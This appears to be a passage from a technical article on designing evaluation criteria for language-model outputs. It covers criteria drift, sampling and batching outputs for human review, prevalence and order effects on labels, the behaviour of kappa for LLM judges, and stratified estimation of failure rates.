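Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort items into named groups under each label. Someone unsure how to label lions can put them in one group, then move the whole group after deciding. In their experiments, people using this method revised more labels and were more consistent than people using ordinary labelling.

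### Learning what one wants, or fitting the sample

Criteria drift could be a form of learning, because people may have standards they can't fully put into words until an output reminds them of one. It could also resemble overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Szymanski and colleagues raise this question but don't settle it.

The rule against the paleo diet is good evidence for learning. The dietitian noticed the mistake in an output, but her reason for calling it a mistake came from her training and would apply to any other output with the same mistake. The same is true of the participant who discovered rules missing from the prompt. Nobody can list every fault in advance, so a criterion isn't suspect merely because someone thought of it after seeing an output.

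The main evidence of overfitting is that some criteria described features the outputs already had. If the three outputs had given clear advice in plain paragraphs, the dietitians might never have asked for bulleted lists, and might have praised paragraphs. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is also worrying, because if people loosen a criterion whenever a model fails it, they can't use it to show that the model is bad.

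Shankar and colleagues point out that instructors often update grading rubrics when they see common errors in students' work. Szymanski and colleagues cite advice that teachers write the rubric before reading the work, so that the work doesn't influence it. A teacher can do both by writing the rubric first, changing it when an unexpected answer shows a gap, and regrading the work already graded.

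An experiment could test whether criteria drift because reviewers are learning or because they are fitting their standards to the sample. One group of reviewers would read a sample in which 10% of outputs contain an ordinary noun among the names, and another group would read a sample in which 60% do. Both groups would then say how many exceptions they would accept. If reviewers are learning, the groups should set similar limits, because the harm done by one stray noun doesn't depend on how often it happens. If they are fitting their standards to the sample, the second group should accept more exceptions. For criteria about presentation, researchers could show the same advice as a list to some dietitians and as paragraphs to others, and see whether each group asks for the format it saw.

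The existing studies suggest that both happen, and that the reason for a criterion can indicate whether it will apply beyond the sample. If a reviewer can explain why a fault would harm the user, the criterion probably will. If the only reason is that a good output had some feature, the reviewer should look for good outputs without it. Even a sensible criterion can be too narrow. An output recommending a third harmful diet would pass a rule against two named diets, so the dietitian would do better to describe what makes a diet harmful.

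A team may also loosen a criterion on purpose because no available model can meet the strict version. The team should record this as a decision about what to release. Otherwise a later reader may think the strict version never mattered.

### Experiments that varied which outputs the criteria writer saw

No published experiment seems to have given people differently chosen samples and compared the criteria they wrote. In the closest experiments, an LLM wrote the criteria.

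Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, had GPT-4.1 write criteria for each prompt, then revise them after comparing pairs of replies. Some pairs came from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and others from a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another version used replies from a wider range of strong models. The researchers tested the criteria on new pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts, checking whether the reply that scored higher on the criteria was the one GPT-4.1 preferred when it judged the pair directly.

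| Pairs shown to the writer | Agreement on stronger replies | Agreement on weaker replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One from the good model | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One from the stronger model | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four from the stronger model | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four from varied strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The figures can fall below 50% because tied scores counted as wrong. Seeing one strong pair helped most with judging strong replies, while one weaker pair helped more with weak ones. Using more pairs helped with both. Variety made little difference, raising agreement by 0.9 points on weaker replies and lowering it by 1.3 on stronger ones. A caption in the study says variety improved accuracy on the stronger replies, but the figures show a small fall. However, models trained with the criteria from varied pairs did slightly better on all the reported measures.

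The criteria also differed in content. In the health prompts, 56.5% of the revisions that added penalties or prohibitions came from weaker pairs, and 55.9% of those that broke a complex criterion into parts came from stronger pairs. These differences are modest but consistent with the idea that bad outputs help a writer list faults, while good ones require finer distinctions. In one medical case, two good replies tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the reply to recommend urgent imaging.

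*RubricCraft* (2026) offers better evidence that variety helps. An LLM wrote criteria for spreadsheet tasks and revised them after seeing attempts at each task. Attempts from three families of models led to revisions on 20 tasks where a single attempt had led to none. On the tasks where the varied attempts changed the criteria, the share of required corrections that the criteria covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) likewise found that an LLM's criteria expanded as comparisons exposed new weaknesses.

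People may respond differently because they get tired, remember earlier outputs and have knowledge that isn't in the prompt. Researchers could test this directly by giving three groups of reviewers 40 outputs each, chosen at random for the first group, by clustering for the second and by searching for failures for the third. They would then count how many known types of fault each reviewer's criteria could catch in outputs that the reviewer hadn't seen.

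### What each sample makes visible

Until someone runs such a test, a team has to reason from what each sample contains.

| Sample | What it shows best | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (random) | What the model usually does and which criteria matter often | Rare faults |
| Diverse | Where a general criterion needs an exception | How often each case comes up |
| Failure-heavy | Types of fault and borderline cases | What a good output looks like |

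A typical sample helps people set sensible limits. One EvalGen participant wanted to see the distribution of word counts before deciding how long an output could be, since unusually long outputs might be rambling. In a diverse sample, the long outputs might come from one unusual kind of request, so they would be a poor guide to normal length.

A diverse sample is more useful for wording criteria. A reviewer who has read only refund requests might require every reply to state an amount, then find that the rule makes no sense for a password reset. A sample with many failures helps the reviewer name faults and decide how serious they are, but it can lead the reviewer to write a list of prohibitions that an empty reply would satisfy.

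Each kind of sample has different gaps, so it makes sense to use all three. Reviewers can first write criteria from the task alone and save a copy, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend for experts. They can then read typical outputs to learn what is normal, diverse ones to find exceptions, and likely failures to find missing criteria. No study has tested this order. Its main advantage is that reviewers can compare their later criteria with the saved copy to see what changed after they read the outputs, especially if they note which output prompted each new criterion.

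### When to stop reading

Reviewers can reasonably stop when new outputs no longer add criteria, but a short run without additions is weak evidence. If a proportion *r* of a large pool would prompt a new criterion, the chance that the next *m* random outputs prompt none is

(1 − *r*)^*m*

If 5% of outputs would add a criterion (*r* = 5%), a reviewer has a 36% chance of reading 20 outputs in a row without adding one. That chance falls below 5% after 59 outputs, or after 149 if *r* is 2%.

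The advice to read 20 examples first is therefore useful for getting started, but stopping there is a poor choice because 20 random outputs from the example pool would include no outputs of kind D about two times in three.

Faults that reviewers have seen only once also give a warning. If one such fault turned up by luck, there are probably others about as rare that didn't. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed, puts the expected number of new faults in the next random output at roughly

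faults seen in exactly one output / outputs read

Suppose reviewers have read 40 random outputs and found five types of fault, three of them only once. The estimated chance that the next output will show a new type is 3/40, or about 1 in 13, so they should probably keep reading. If they have read 100 outputs and only one type has appeared exactly once, the estimated chance is 1 in 100. Whether they should keep reading then depends on how much harm a rare fault could do.

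Both calculations require randomly chosen outputs. If reviewers read outputs from a search for failures, a long run without new criteria may only mean that the search keeps finding the same faults. In *RubricCraft*, for example, the procedure left 80% of the initial sets of criteria unchanged and settled 99% of them within two revisions, yet the varied attempts still exposed gaps that a single attempt had missed.

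Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because reviewers adapt them to the outputs they see, and any change to the prompt or model can produce new outputs. They compare the situation to courts, where new cases keep raising questions about existing law. A team can stop revising its criteria for now, but it should read some new outputs after each major change.

### When to regrade

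Grades given before a criterion changed may no longer match it. How many outputs need regrading depends on the change.

If the team adds a criterion, someone should check every earlier output against it, because reviewers may have overlooked the fault it describes before the criterion existed. The person checking doesn't need to reconsider the other criteria.

If the team loosens a criterion, reviewers need to reread only the outputs that failed it. Suppose the team changes a rule from "all names must be proper nouns" to "most names must be proper nouns". Any output that passed the old rule also passes the new one, so if 12 of 40 graded outputs failed the old rule, reviewers need to reread only those 12. If the team tightens a criterion, reviewers need to reread only the outputs that passed. A change that does both, such as a new definition of a hashtag, may affect any output that contains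 a hashtag.

This works only if reviewers record a grade for each criterion and note which version of the criterion they used. Several EvalGen participants wanted to grade each criterion separately. If each output has only one overall grade, the reviewer has to reread every bad output.

Reviewers can also change how strictly they apply a criterion without rewriting it. To detect this, a team can mix a fixed set of earlier outputs into later rounds and hide the old grades. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used repeated ideas in this way to measure changes between two rounds of ratings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used unchanged pairs of models to remove most of a shared drift in users' verdicts. If more grades in the fixed set change in one direction than the other, the team should discuss the criterion and regrade the borderline outputs.

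### Tools that group outputs to refine criteria

*MetricMate*, by Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, describes a tool for people who can recognise a bad output but struggle to explain what is wrong with it. The researchers had seen this difficulty in a preliminary study in which six people wrote criteria after reading 50 randomly chosen outputs from a hospital chatbot. The six also disagreed about what they wanted. One wanted the chatbot to skip expressions of sympathy, while two others considered them a strength.

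MetricMate lets the user drag similar outputs into groups, and an LLM then suggests what distinguishes the groups. This is a sensible use of grouping because the user decides which outputs belong together. The tool also forms clusters automatically. It measures how close each output's embedding is to a criterion's embedding and starts a new cluster wherever the distance jumps. An LLM then turns each cluster into a suggested check. These clusters may be less helpful because they may reflect topic more than quality. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had not yet tested the tool in a formal user study.

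*ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, which derives rules from people's edits. When an instructor corrects LLM-written feedback on a student's code, the tool proposes a general rule based on the correction. If the instructor deletes a complete solution, for instance, the rule might be to remove complete solutions from all feedback. The tool tries the rule on other students' work, highlights the matching text and groups the matches into clusters, so that the instructor can see where the rule is too broad or too narrow.

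In a test with 16 instructors, the final feedback met 91% of the instructors' own criteria with ValiAssist and 57% with a tool that used criteria in ordinary language. Instructors also corrected 77% of faulty criteria with ValiAssist and 32% with the other tool. They repeatedly applied a criterion, looked at the results and revised it. The test compared whole tools, so it doesn't show how much the clusters helped. *Evalet* (2025) splits outputs into fragments, which users can attach to a criterion as good or bad examples.

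### Testing criteria on fresh outputs

A new set of outputs can show whether the criteria work beyond the sample they were based on. A reviewer should first give each output an overall verdict, then apply each criterion. If a bad output passes every criterion, the criteria have missed a problem, and if a good output fails one, that criterion may be too strict or tied to a feature of the first sample. A second person who hasn't seen the first sample should repeat the exercise, because the first reviewer's overall verdicts may have changed along with the criteria.

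The fresh set should include outputs from another model or an earlier prompt where possible. If every good output in the original sample used bulleted lists, more outputs from the same model may use them too, and the test won't show whether the lists matter.

Adding criteria can improve coverage but also bring in bad ones. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) had a program learn criteria from experts' comments and refine them. Refinement mainly helped it recover more of the criteria in a reference list, but in some subjects it also added more inappropriate ones. Overall agreement with the list improved in four of six subjects. One safeguard is to keep criteria that come up repeatedly. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) built its criteria from expectations, such as clear structure and explicit sources, that experts expressed across many queries.

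*Rubricon* (2026) uses one set of responses to build criteria and another to assess them. In a medical example, the final criteria ranked eight responses much as a physician's criteria did, with a correlation of 0.925, compared with 0.613 for the first version. The method also removes some criteria that every response in the first set satisfies, on the grounds that future responses are unlikely to have the faults those criteria check for.

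Removing such criteria is reasonable when the goal is to rank similar responses, but risky when the goal is to catch rare failures. A random sample of eight outputs from the example pool would include none of kind D about 85% of the time, so a criterion written for kind D would usually look unnecessary. If the fault could seriously harm someone, the team should keep the criterion even when every output in the sample passes it.

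## How the mix and order of outputs change the labels

Criteria drift changes the standard that reviewers say they are using, but their verdicts can also change while the written criteria stay the same. For example, if a criterion requires replies to be clear, a reviewer may pass a slightly muddled reply after reading ten confusing ones, then fail a similar reply after reading ten excellent ones.

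### When clear cases become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues studied this kind of shift in seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, 21 people saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end, and the share then fell in steps to 6% from dot 351 onwards. People in this second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while those in the first group judged the colours the same way at the end as at the start.

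The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots fell all at once. When the share rose from 6% to 50% instead, people became less willing to call a dot blue. In another experiment, the researchers asked some people to answer consistently, and gave others the same instruction with a $10 bonus for following it. The statistical model's estimate of the effect was about 22 with no instruction, 28 with the instruction alone and 15 with the instruction and the bonus. The bonus seems to have reduced the effect a little, but did not remove it.

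The experiment closest to reviewing AI outputs used written proposals for scientific studies. Acting as members of an ethics board, 84 people approved or rejected 240 of them. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. A third of the proposals shown to one group were unethical throughout, while the share shown to the other group fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, the second group was rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, while the first group's standard had not changed.

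A team could easily recreate these conditions by accident. Suppose reviewers read ten outputs of each kind from the pool of 1,000, starting with kind D and ending with kind A. On average, they would see 8 bad outputs in the first ten, then 2.5, 1 and 0.2 in the next three sets of ten. By the time they reached the routine replies in kind A, they might fail borderline ones that they would have passed earlier, and the team would think these replies were worse than they are.

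The dots whose labels changed were mostly in the middle of the range. A similar shift in a review would therefore matter most for criteria with many borderline outputs, such as tone or clarity. It should matter less when checking whether a reply contains an invented phone number.

### When people miss rare faults instead

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the blue dots with a large body of work, mostly on visual search, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

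The direction of the effect seems to depend partly on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who learned after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, that effect disappeared, and people leaned slightly the other way, though this could have been chance. The mix of images in one block also affected people's decisions in the next.

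*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses experiments in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not, knowing what share of each block was cancerous. When the share was 10%, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. The majority verdict of seven people missed slightly more, because a majority vote magnifies errors that most voters make.

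Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells throughout. The platform mixed in test images with known answers and gave people feedback on those. When 20% of the test images were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones, so the mix of test images can change how people label the other images.

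People who review open-ended outputs usually get no feedback, because nobody has a correct answer to compare with. The blue-dot result is therefore more likely, unless the team tests reviewers with known answers and shows them the results. But this is an inference from studies of dots, faces, proposals and medical images. No published experiment seems to have varied the share of bad outputs while people graded a language model's outputs.

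### Contrast, range and the previous output

An item can seem worse after a good one or better after a bad one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. An annotator who scored texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a tendency to give lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

The psychologist Allen Parducci's range–frequency theory, from 1965, describes how a whole set of items affects the judgement of one. In its usual form,

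judgement = *w* × range value + (1 − *w*) × rank value

The range value is the item's position between the worst item in the set (0) and the best (1). The rank value is the share of the other items that rank below it. The weight *w* sets how much each value counts. The table shows what happens to an output with a quality of 60 in three sets of five, with *w* = 0.5.

| Qualities in the set | Range value | Rank value | Judgement of the output at 60 |
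|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 20, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 50, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A reviewer who passes anything rated above 0.5 would pass the output at 60 only in the first set, where most of the others are worse. The third set differs from the second only in its worst output, yet the rating of the output at 60 falls further. If people grade outputs this way, a sample with many failures will make mediocre outputs look acceptable.

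The order of items within a set also affects the labels. Using existing datasets, *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found that people in two yes-or-no tasks were less likely to repeat the answer they had just given, even after allowing for the correct answer. Among the more accurate workers, the odds of repeating an answer fell by about 16% when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 43% when they judged which of two events came first. People may have judged each item by contrast with the one before, or they may have expected the answers to alternate.

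Machine translation scores moved the opposite way. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging 15 people's scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 saw the translations in the same order. Some of the gap may reflect chance differences between the translations. When Mathur and colleagues controlled for each translation's average score, an increase of one standard deviation in the previous score raised the next by only 0.03, though that average contains some of the same bias. The effect was about three times as strong in the first third of a session as in the last third, so people seem to need time to settle on a scale.

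Even the order of questions about a single text can change its labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when one screen also asked about hate speech, and 33.8% when the questions were in a different order. Reviewers who grade each output on several criteria should therefore all see the criteria in the same arrangement.

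### Evidence from people grading language models

The best evidence on model outputs comes from blind votes on Chatbot Arena, where users can vote that both replies are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1.26 million votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share rose for all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

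Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. But voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. Asking reviewers which of two outputs is better may therefore produce more stable labels than asking whether an output is good enough.

The study found no contrast effect between consecutive comparisons, as voters were no harsher after seeing a strong model in the previous one. The slow rise could mean that better models raised people's expectations, but the models on the site improved almost steadily over time, so other gradual changes could also explain it. Voters also wrote their own prompts, which may have changed over time. Controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty hardly changed the trend, but the data did not include their text.

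Reviewers' psychological state may also affect their labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that people under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer replies that offer emotional validation. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper calls for direct evidence from raters.

LLM judges can also show order effects when they grade many outputs in one conversation. *AMEL* (2026) gave three small models 21 items each, either with the clearly good items first and the clearly bad ones last, or with the two types interleaved. The order significantly affected the verdicts. When the good items came first, the chance of a "no" rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth item, but some of that rise was correct because the items were getting worse. Starting a new conversation for each output avoids the problem.

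### Equal accuracy with different errors

The types of error in a sample can also affect people's overall impression of a system. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted requests for meetings. Each participant dealt with 20 emails using one of two versions, both of which were right about 10 of them.

| Version | Requests found | Other emails correctly left alone | False highlights | Missed requests |
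|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few misses | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Few false highlights | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

The analysis covered 325 people. Those who used the version with few misses estimated its accuracy at about 71%, compared with 58% for the other version. They also rated their acceptance of it half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest this happened because users could easily ignore a false highlight but had to schedule the meeting by hand when the system missed a request.

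The counts imply that 7 of the 20 emails contained a request in one version and 13 in the other, so the versions differed in how much work they gave participants as well as in their errors. The result is still a good reason not to ask reviewers for a general impression of how often a model is right. They should grade each output, and the team should count the verdicts and list the types of error separately. Timing can also affect impressions. In a study of 364 people, Šabanović, Kapadia and a colleague (2025) found that trust in a classifier depended on its accuracy, when its errors came and how severe they were.

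### The same judge with two values of kappa

The mix of outputs can change a measure of agreement even when every individual verdict stays the same. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which the labels match. *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance if each side failed the same number of outputs as before but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

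If an LLM judge is right on 90% of bad outputs and 90% of good ones, and the human labels are all correct, its verdicts on the pool of 1,000 would be as follows.

| | Judge fails | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Good | 93 | 837 | 930 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

The labels match on 900 outputs, so *p*ₒ = 0.90. The chance of a match is

*p*ₑ = 0.07 × 0.156 + 0.93 × 0.844 ≈ 0.796

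and therefore

*κ* = (0.90 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796) ≈ 0.51

Only 63 of the judge's 156 alarms are right, or 40%.

Now suppose people grade equal numbers of outputs from the four kinds, so that 29.25% of the sample is bad on average. The judge fails 90% of those and 10% of the rest, which comes to 33.4% of the sample. Then

*p*ₑ = 0.2925 × 0.334 + 0.7075 × 0.666 ≈ 0.569

*κ* = (0.90 − 0.569) / (1 − 0.569) ≈ 0.77

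and about 79% of its alarms are right. The judge still agrees with people 90% of the time, but a team that required a kappa of 0.6 would reject it in the first case and accept it in the second.

This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every kind of output, which may be false. Judge X, from the discussion of fitting, caught every bad output of kinds A, B and C but none of kind D. If it wrongly fails 10% of good outputs, its kappa is about 0.45 in the pool and 0.25 in the sample with equal numbers of each kind. Adding bad outputs lowers this judge's kappa because many of them are of kind D, which it can't detect.

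The calculation also assumes that the human labels are right. If reviewers missed 40% of the bad outputs at random and never failed a good one, the first judge's measured kappa in the pool would drop from 0.51 to 0.34, and only 24% of its alarms would seem correct. Reviewers' miss rate can also change with the mix, so a difference in kappa between two samples may come from the arithmetic of kappa, the judge or the reviewers.

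### Designing the batches

The simplest precaution is to keep the mix steady throughout the review. If a team has ten outputs of each of four kinds, it can make five batches of eight, with two of each kind in every batch. Each batch then has about 2.3 bad outputs on average, instead of 8 in the first ten outputs and almost none in the last ten. A team that doesn't know the kinds can use clusters or a rough automatic score to balance the batches. Teams should also shuffle randomly sampled outputs together with those from a search for failures, especially if they plan to compare the grades of the two groups.

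Reviewers can apply the wrong standard even when the mix of good and bad outputs stays the same throughout a session. Those who see 29% bad outputs may be more lenient towards a borderline reply than those who see 7%, although neither group's standard changes during the session.

Within each batch, every reviewer should see the outputs in a separate random order, as Mathur and colleagues recommend. The effects of order then tend to cancel when the team averages several people's labels, but not when an output has only one reviewer. Starting with a few practice outputs and discarding their grades would also help if reviewers need time to settle on a scale.

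Random order protects comparisons between groups better than it protects absolute rates. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled passages from research papers, including for whether the passages annoyed them. In one group of papers, the share of passages that annoyed one annotator rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Because the passages were in random order, this drift should have affected all groups of papers about equally. For the same reason, a team comparing two models should put outputs from both in every batch.

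Anchor items are the hidden repeats that help a team detect drift. The same study used 80 per annotator, and the two annotators kept their original labels on 61 and 67 of them. Many of the anchors should be borderline outputs, because people will probably give the clear ones the same grade even after their standard has shifted. The team also needs more than a handful. If a shift would change the verdict on 10% of anchors, a team with ten anchors would miss it about 35% of the time, and a team with 30 about 4% of the time. Reviewers may remember the repeats, so the team should space them far apart.

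Anchors can help correct drift as well as detect it. On Chatbot Arena, subtracting the drift in other models' results cut the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. That correction relied on a very large number of votes, and it worked because the drift was similar for almost every model. With 30 anchors, a team can probably detect a large shift but not measure it precisely.

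Reviewers can also keep a few known good, bad and borderline examples beside the outputs they are grading, so that everyone has the same points of comparison whatever they have just read. Whoever chooses the examples sets the standard. Levari and colleagues' results suggest that telling people to be consistent won't be enough to prevent a shift, but none of the experiments described here tested whether keeping such examples in view would prevent one.

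Giving people feedback on known examples is riskier. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake-ID checks, found no support for using feedback to stop people missing rare fakes. Epping and colleagues had more success with known answers when they used them to correct the labels afterwards. People estimated the probability that a cell was cancerous, and a program adjusted each estimate *p* to *f*:

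ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*

It chose *α* and *β* to fit the images with known answers. When 20% of those images were cancerous, the combined yes-or-no verdicts of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. After the program adjusted both the individual estimates and their average, the miss rate was about 9%, and about 3% of healthy cells were wrongly flagged. Adjusting only the individual estimates increased the miss rate. This method needs many items with definite answers, which are hard to get for open-ended writing.

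Anyone who regrades borderline outputs after a shift should mix early and late ones in a new random order. Regrading only the late ones would repeat the original problem, because the reviewer would again see part of the sample separately. A second round uses part of the budget, and it can drift too, so it should include its own anchors.

A report on the labels should give the number of outputs people reviewed from each kind or cluster, the number they judged bad and the order they read them in. If reviewers received feedback on test items, the report should also give the share of those items that were bad. For an LLM judge, the table of 63, 7, 93 and 837 is more useful than kappa alone because readers can use it to calculate kappa for a different share of bad outputs, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same.

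## Estimating rates from a sample that was not drawn evenly

The counts of outputs reviewed and judged bad in each kind also allow a team to estimate how common failures are in the whole pool. They can't use the raw figure from an uneven sample. Ten outputs of each kind from the pool of 1,000 are 29.25% bad on average, compared with 7% for the pool, because kind D fills a quarter of the sample but only 2% of the pool. Weighting each kind by its share of the pool recovers the true rate:

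0.70 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.08 × 25% + 0.02 × 80% = 7%

### Weighting groups or single outputs

Statisticians call the groups strata, and this calculation the stratified estimator:

rate = Σ *W*ₕ × *b*ₕ / *n*ₕ, summed over the groups *h*

Here *W*ₕ is the group's share of the pool, *n*ₕ the number of its outputs that people reviewed, and *b*ₕ the number they judged bad. Suppose reviewers find 0, 1, 3 and 8 bad outputs among the ten reviewed from each of kinds A, B, C and D. The raw rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%. The stratified estimate is 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 6%.

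The inverse-probability estimator, also known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each output separately:

rate = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ, summed over the reviewed outputs

where *N* is the size of the pool, *y*ᵢ is 1 if output *i* is bad and 0 if it is good, and *π*ᵢ is its inclusion probability. An output of kind B had a chance of 10 in 200, so it stands for 20 outputs. One of kind C stands for 8, and one of kind D for 2. The bad outputs therefore stand for 1 × 20 + 3 × 8 + 8 × 2 = 60 outputs, which is again 6% of the pool. This version also works without groups, for instance when a program gives each output a chance that depends on how suspicious it looks.

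Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over repeated draws. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any division into groups, as long as every group gets at least one review and the picks within it are random. Clusters that mix good and bad outputs therefore make the estimate less precise without biasing it. But leaving out a group does introduce bias. For example, if kind D's share of the reviews rounded down to zero, the estimate would average 5.4%. Merging very small clusters before drawing the sample avoids this.

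### Outputs with no chance of selection

Neither estimator works if a program always picks the output nearest each cluster's centre. That output has an inclusion probability of 1 and the others in the cluster have a probability of 0, so weighting cannot make up for their absence.

Suppose the clusters match the four kinds, and the central output is good in A, B and C but bad in D. Weighting by cluster size gives an estimated failure rate of 2%. Repeating the selection gives the same four outputs and the same 2%, so averaging over repeats doesn't reduce the error. DiffUse also picks one fixed input per cluster, so inverse-probability weights can't remove its bias towards the winner.

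A team can still read the central outputs if it treats each one as its own group. In kind A, the central output would count once, and nine random picks would each stand for about 78 of the other 699 outputs.

### How precise 40 reviews can be

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. The standard error measures how much the estimate varies between samples. For a random sample of 40 it is

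√(0.07 × 0.93 / 40) = 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points

This ignores the finite-pool correction, a small reduction that applies when the sample is a noticeable part of the pool. For a stratified sample, the square of the standard error is

Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

where *p*ₕ is the share of bad outputs in the group. The table gives the quantities needed to compare allocations, with *v* standing for *p*(1 − *p*).

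| Kind | *W* | *v* | *W*²*v* | *Wv* | *W*√*v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.0196 | 0.00960 | 0.01372 | 0.0980 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.0900 | 0.00360 | 0.01800 | 0.0600 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.1875 | 0.00120 | 0.01500 | 0.0346 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.1600 | 0.00006 | 0.00320 | 0.0080 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.01447 | 0.04992 | 0.2006 |

With equal allocation, every *n*ₕ is 10, so the standard error is √(0.01447 / 10). With proportional allocation, *n*ₕ is 40*W*ₕ, which cancels one *W*ₕ and gives √(0.04992 / 40). The best allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described, makes *n*ₕ proportional to *W*ₕ√*v*ₕ and gives 0.2006 / √40.

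| Allocation | Reviews of A, B, C, D | Standard error | Random reviews needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 28, 8, 3.2, 0.8 on average | 4.0 points | 40 |
| Equal | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3.8 points | 45 |
| Proportional | 28, 8, 3.2, 0.8 | 3.5 points | 52 |
| Best | 19.5, 12, 6.9, 1.6 | 3.2 points | 65 |

Kind A causes two thirds of the variance under equal allocation. One bad output among the ten sampled from it adds 7 percentage points to the estimate, while one bad output of kind D adds 0.2. The sample contains no bad output of kind A 82% of the time, and the estimate then averages 5.6%. When the sample contains one, the estimate averages 12.6%.

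No allocation of 40 reviews gives a precise estimate. In a much larger pool with the same mix, a standard error of 1 percentage point would take about 650 reviews chosen at random, 500 with proportional allocation, or 400 with the best allocation.

The best allocation also depends on how variable each kind is, which the team doesn't know before the review. Suppose a small pilot finds nothing wrong with kind A, so the team gives it 4 of the 40 reviews and the other kinds 16, 14 and 6. The standard error is then 5.2 points, larger than with random sampling.

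Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, ran into this problem when they tried to estimate the average expert rating of English–German and Chinese–English translations from 5% to 50% of the segments. Grouping segments by document and allocating reviews in proportion reduced the average error by 8% for German and 14% for Chinese, compared with random sampling. When they aimed for the best allocation, using automatic metrics to guess how variable each document was, the error rose by about a quarter. Both methods they tried for updating these guesses with the ratings collected so far did worse than random sampling.

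Liu and colleagues had more success with guessed variability. They had a small model answer each benchmark question ten times. They then used the disagreement between its answers to sort the questions into five groups and decide how many from each to label. On one benchmark, their method's average squared error was 84% of random sampling's, compared with 91% for either equal or proportional allocation and 83% for the theoretical best. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling.

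One reason it worked may be that it limits the damage from a bad guess. The number of labels per group is proportional to

*N*ₕ × (√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)) + 0.75)

where *N*ₕ is the size of the group and *p*ₕ is the average share of the small model's ten answers that agree with its most common answer. The square root never exceeds 0.5, so no group gets more than five thirds as many labels per question as another. With the same constant, a team that wrongly thought kind A had no bad outputs, but was right about the other kinds, would still give it about 25 of the 40 reviews. The comparison itself is a little noisy, since with 100 labels the method appeared to beat the theoretical best by 5 points.

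### Adjusting for a lucky or unlucky sample

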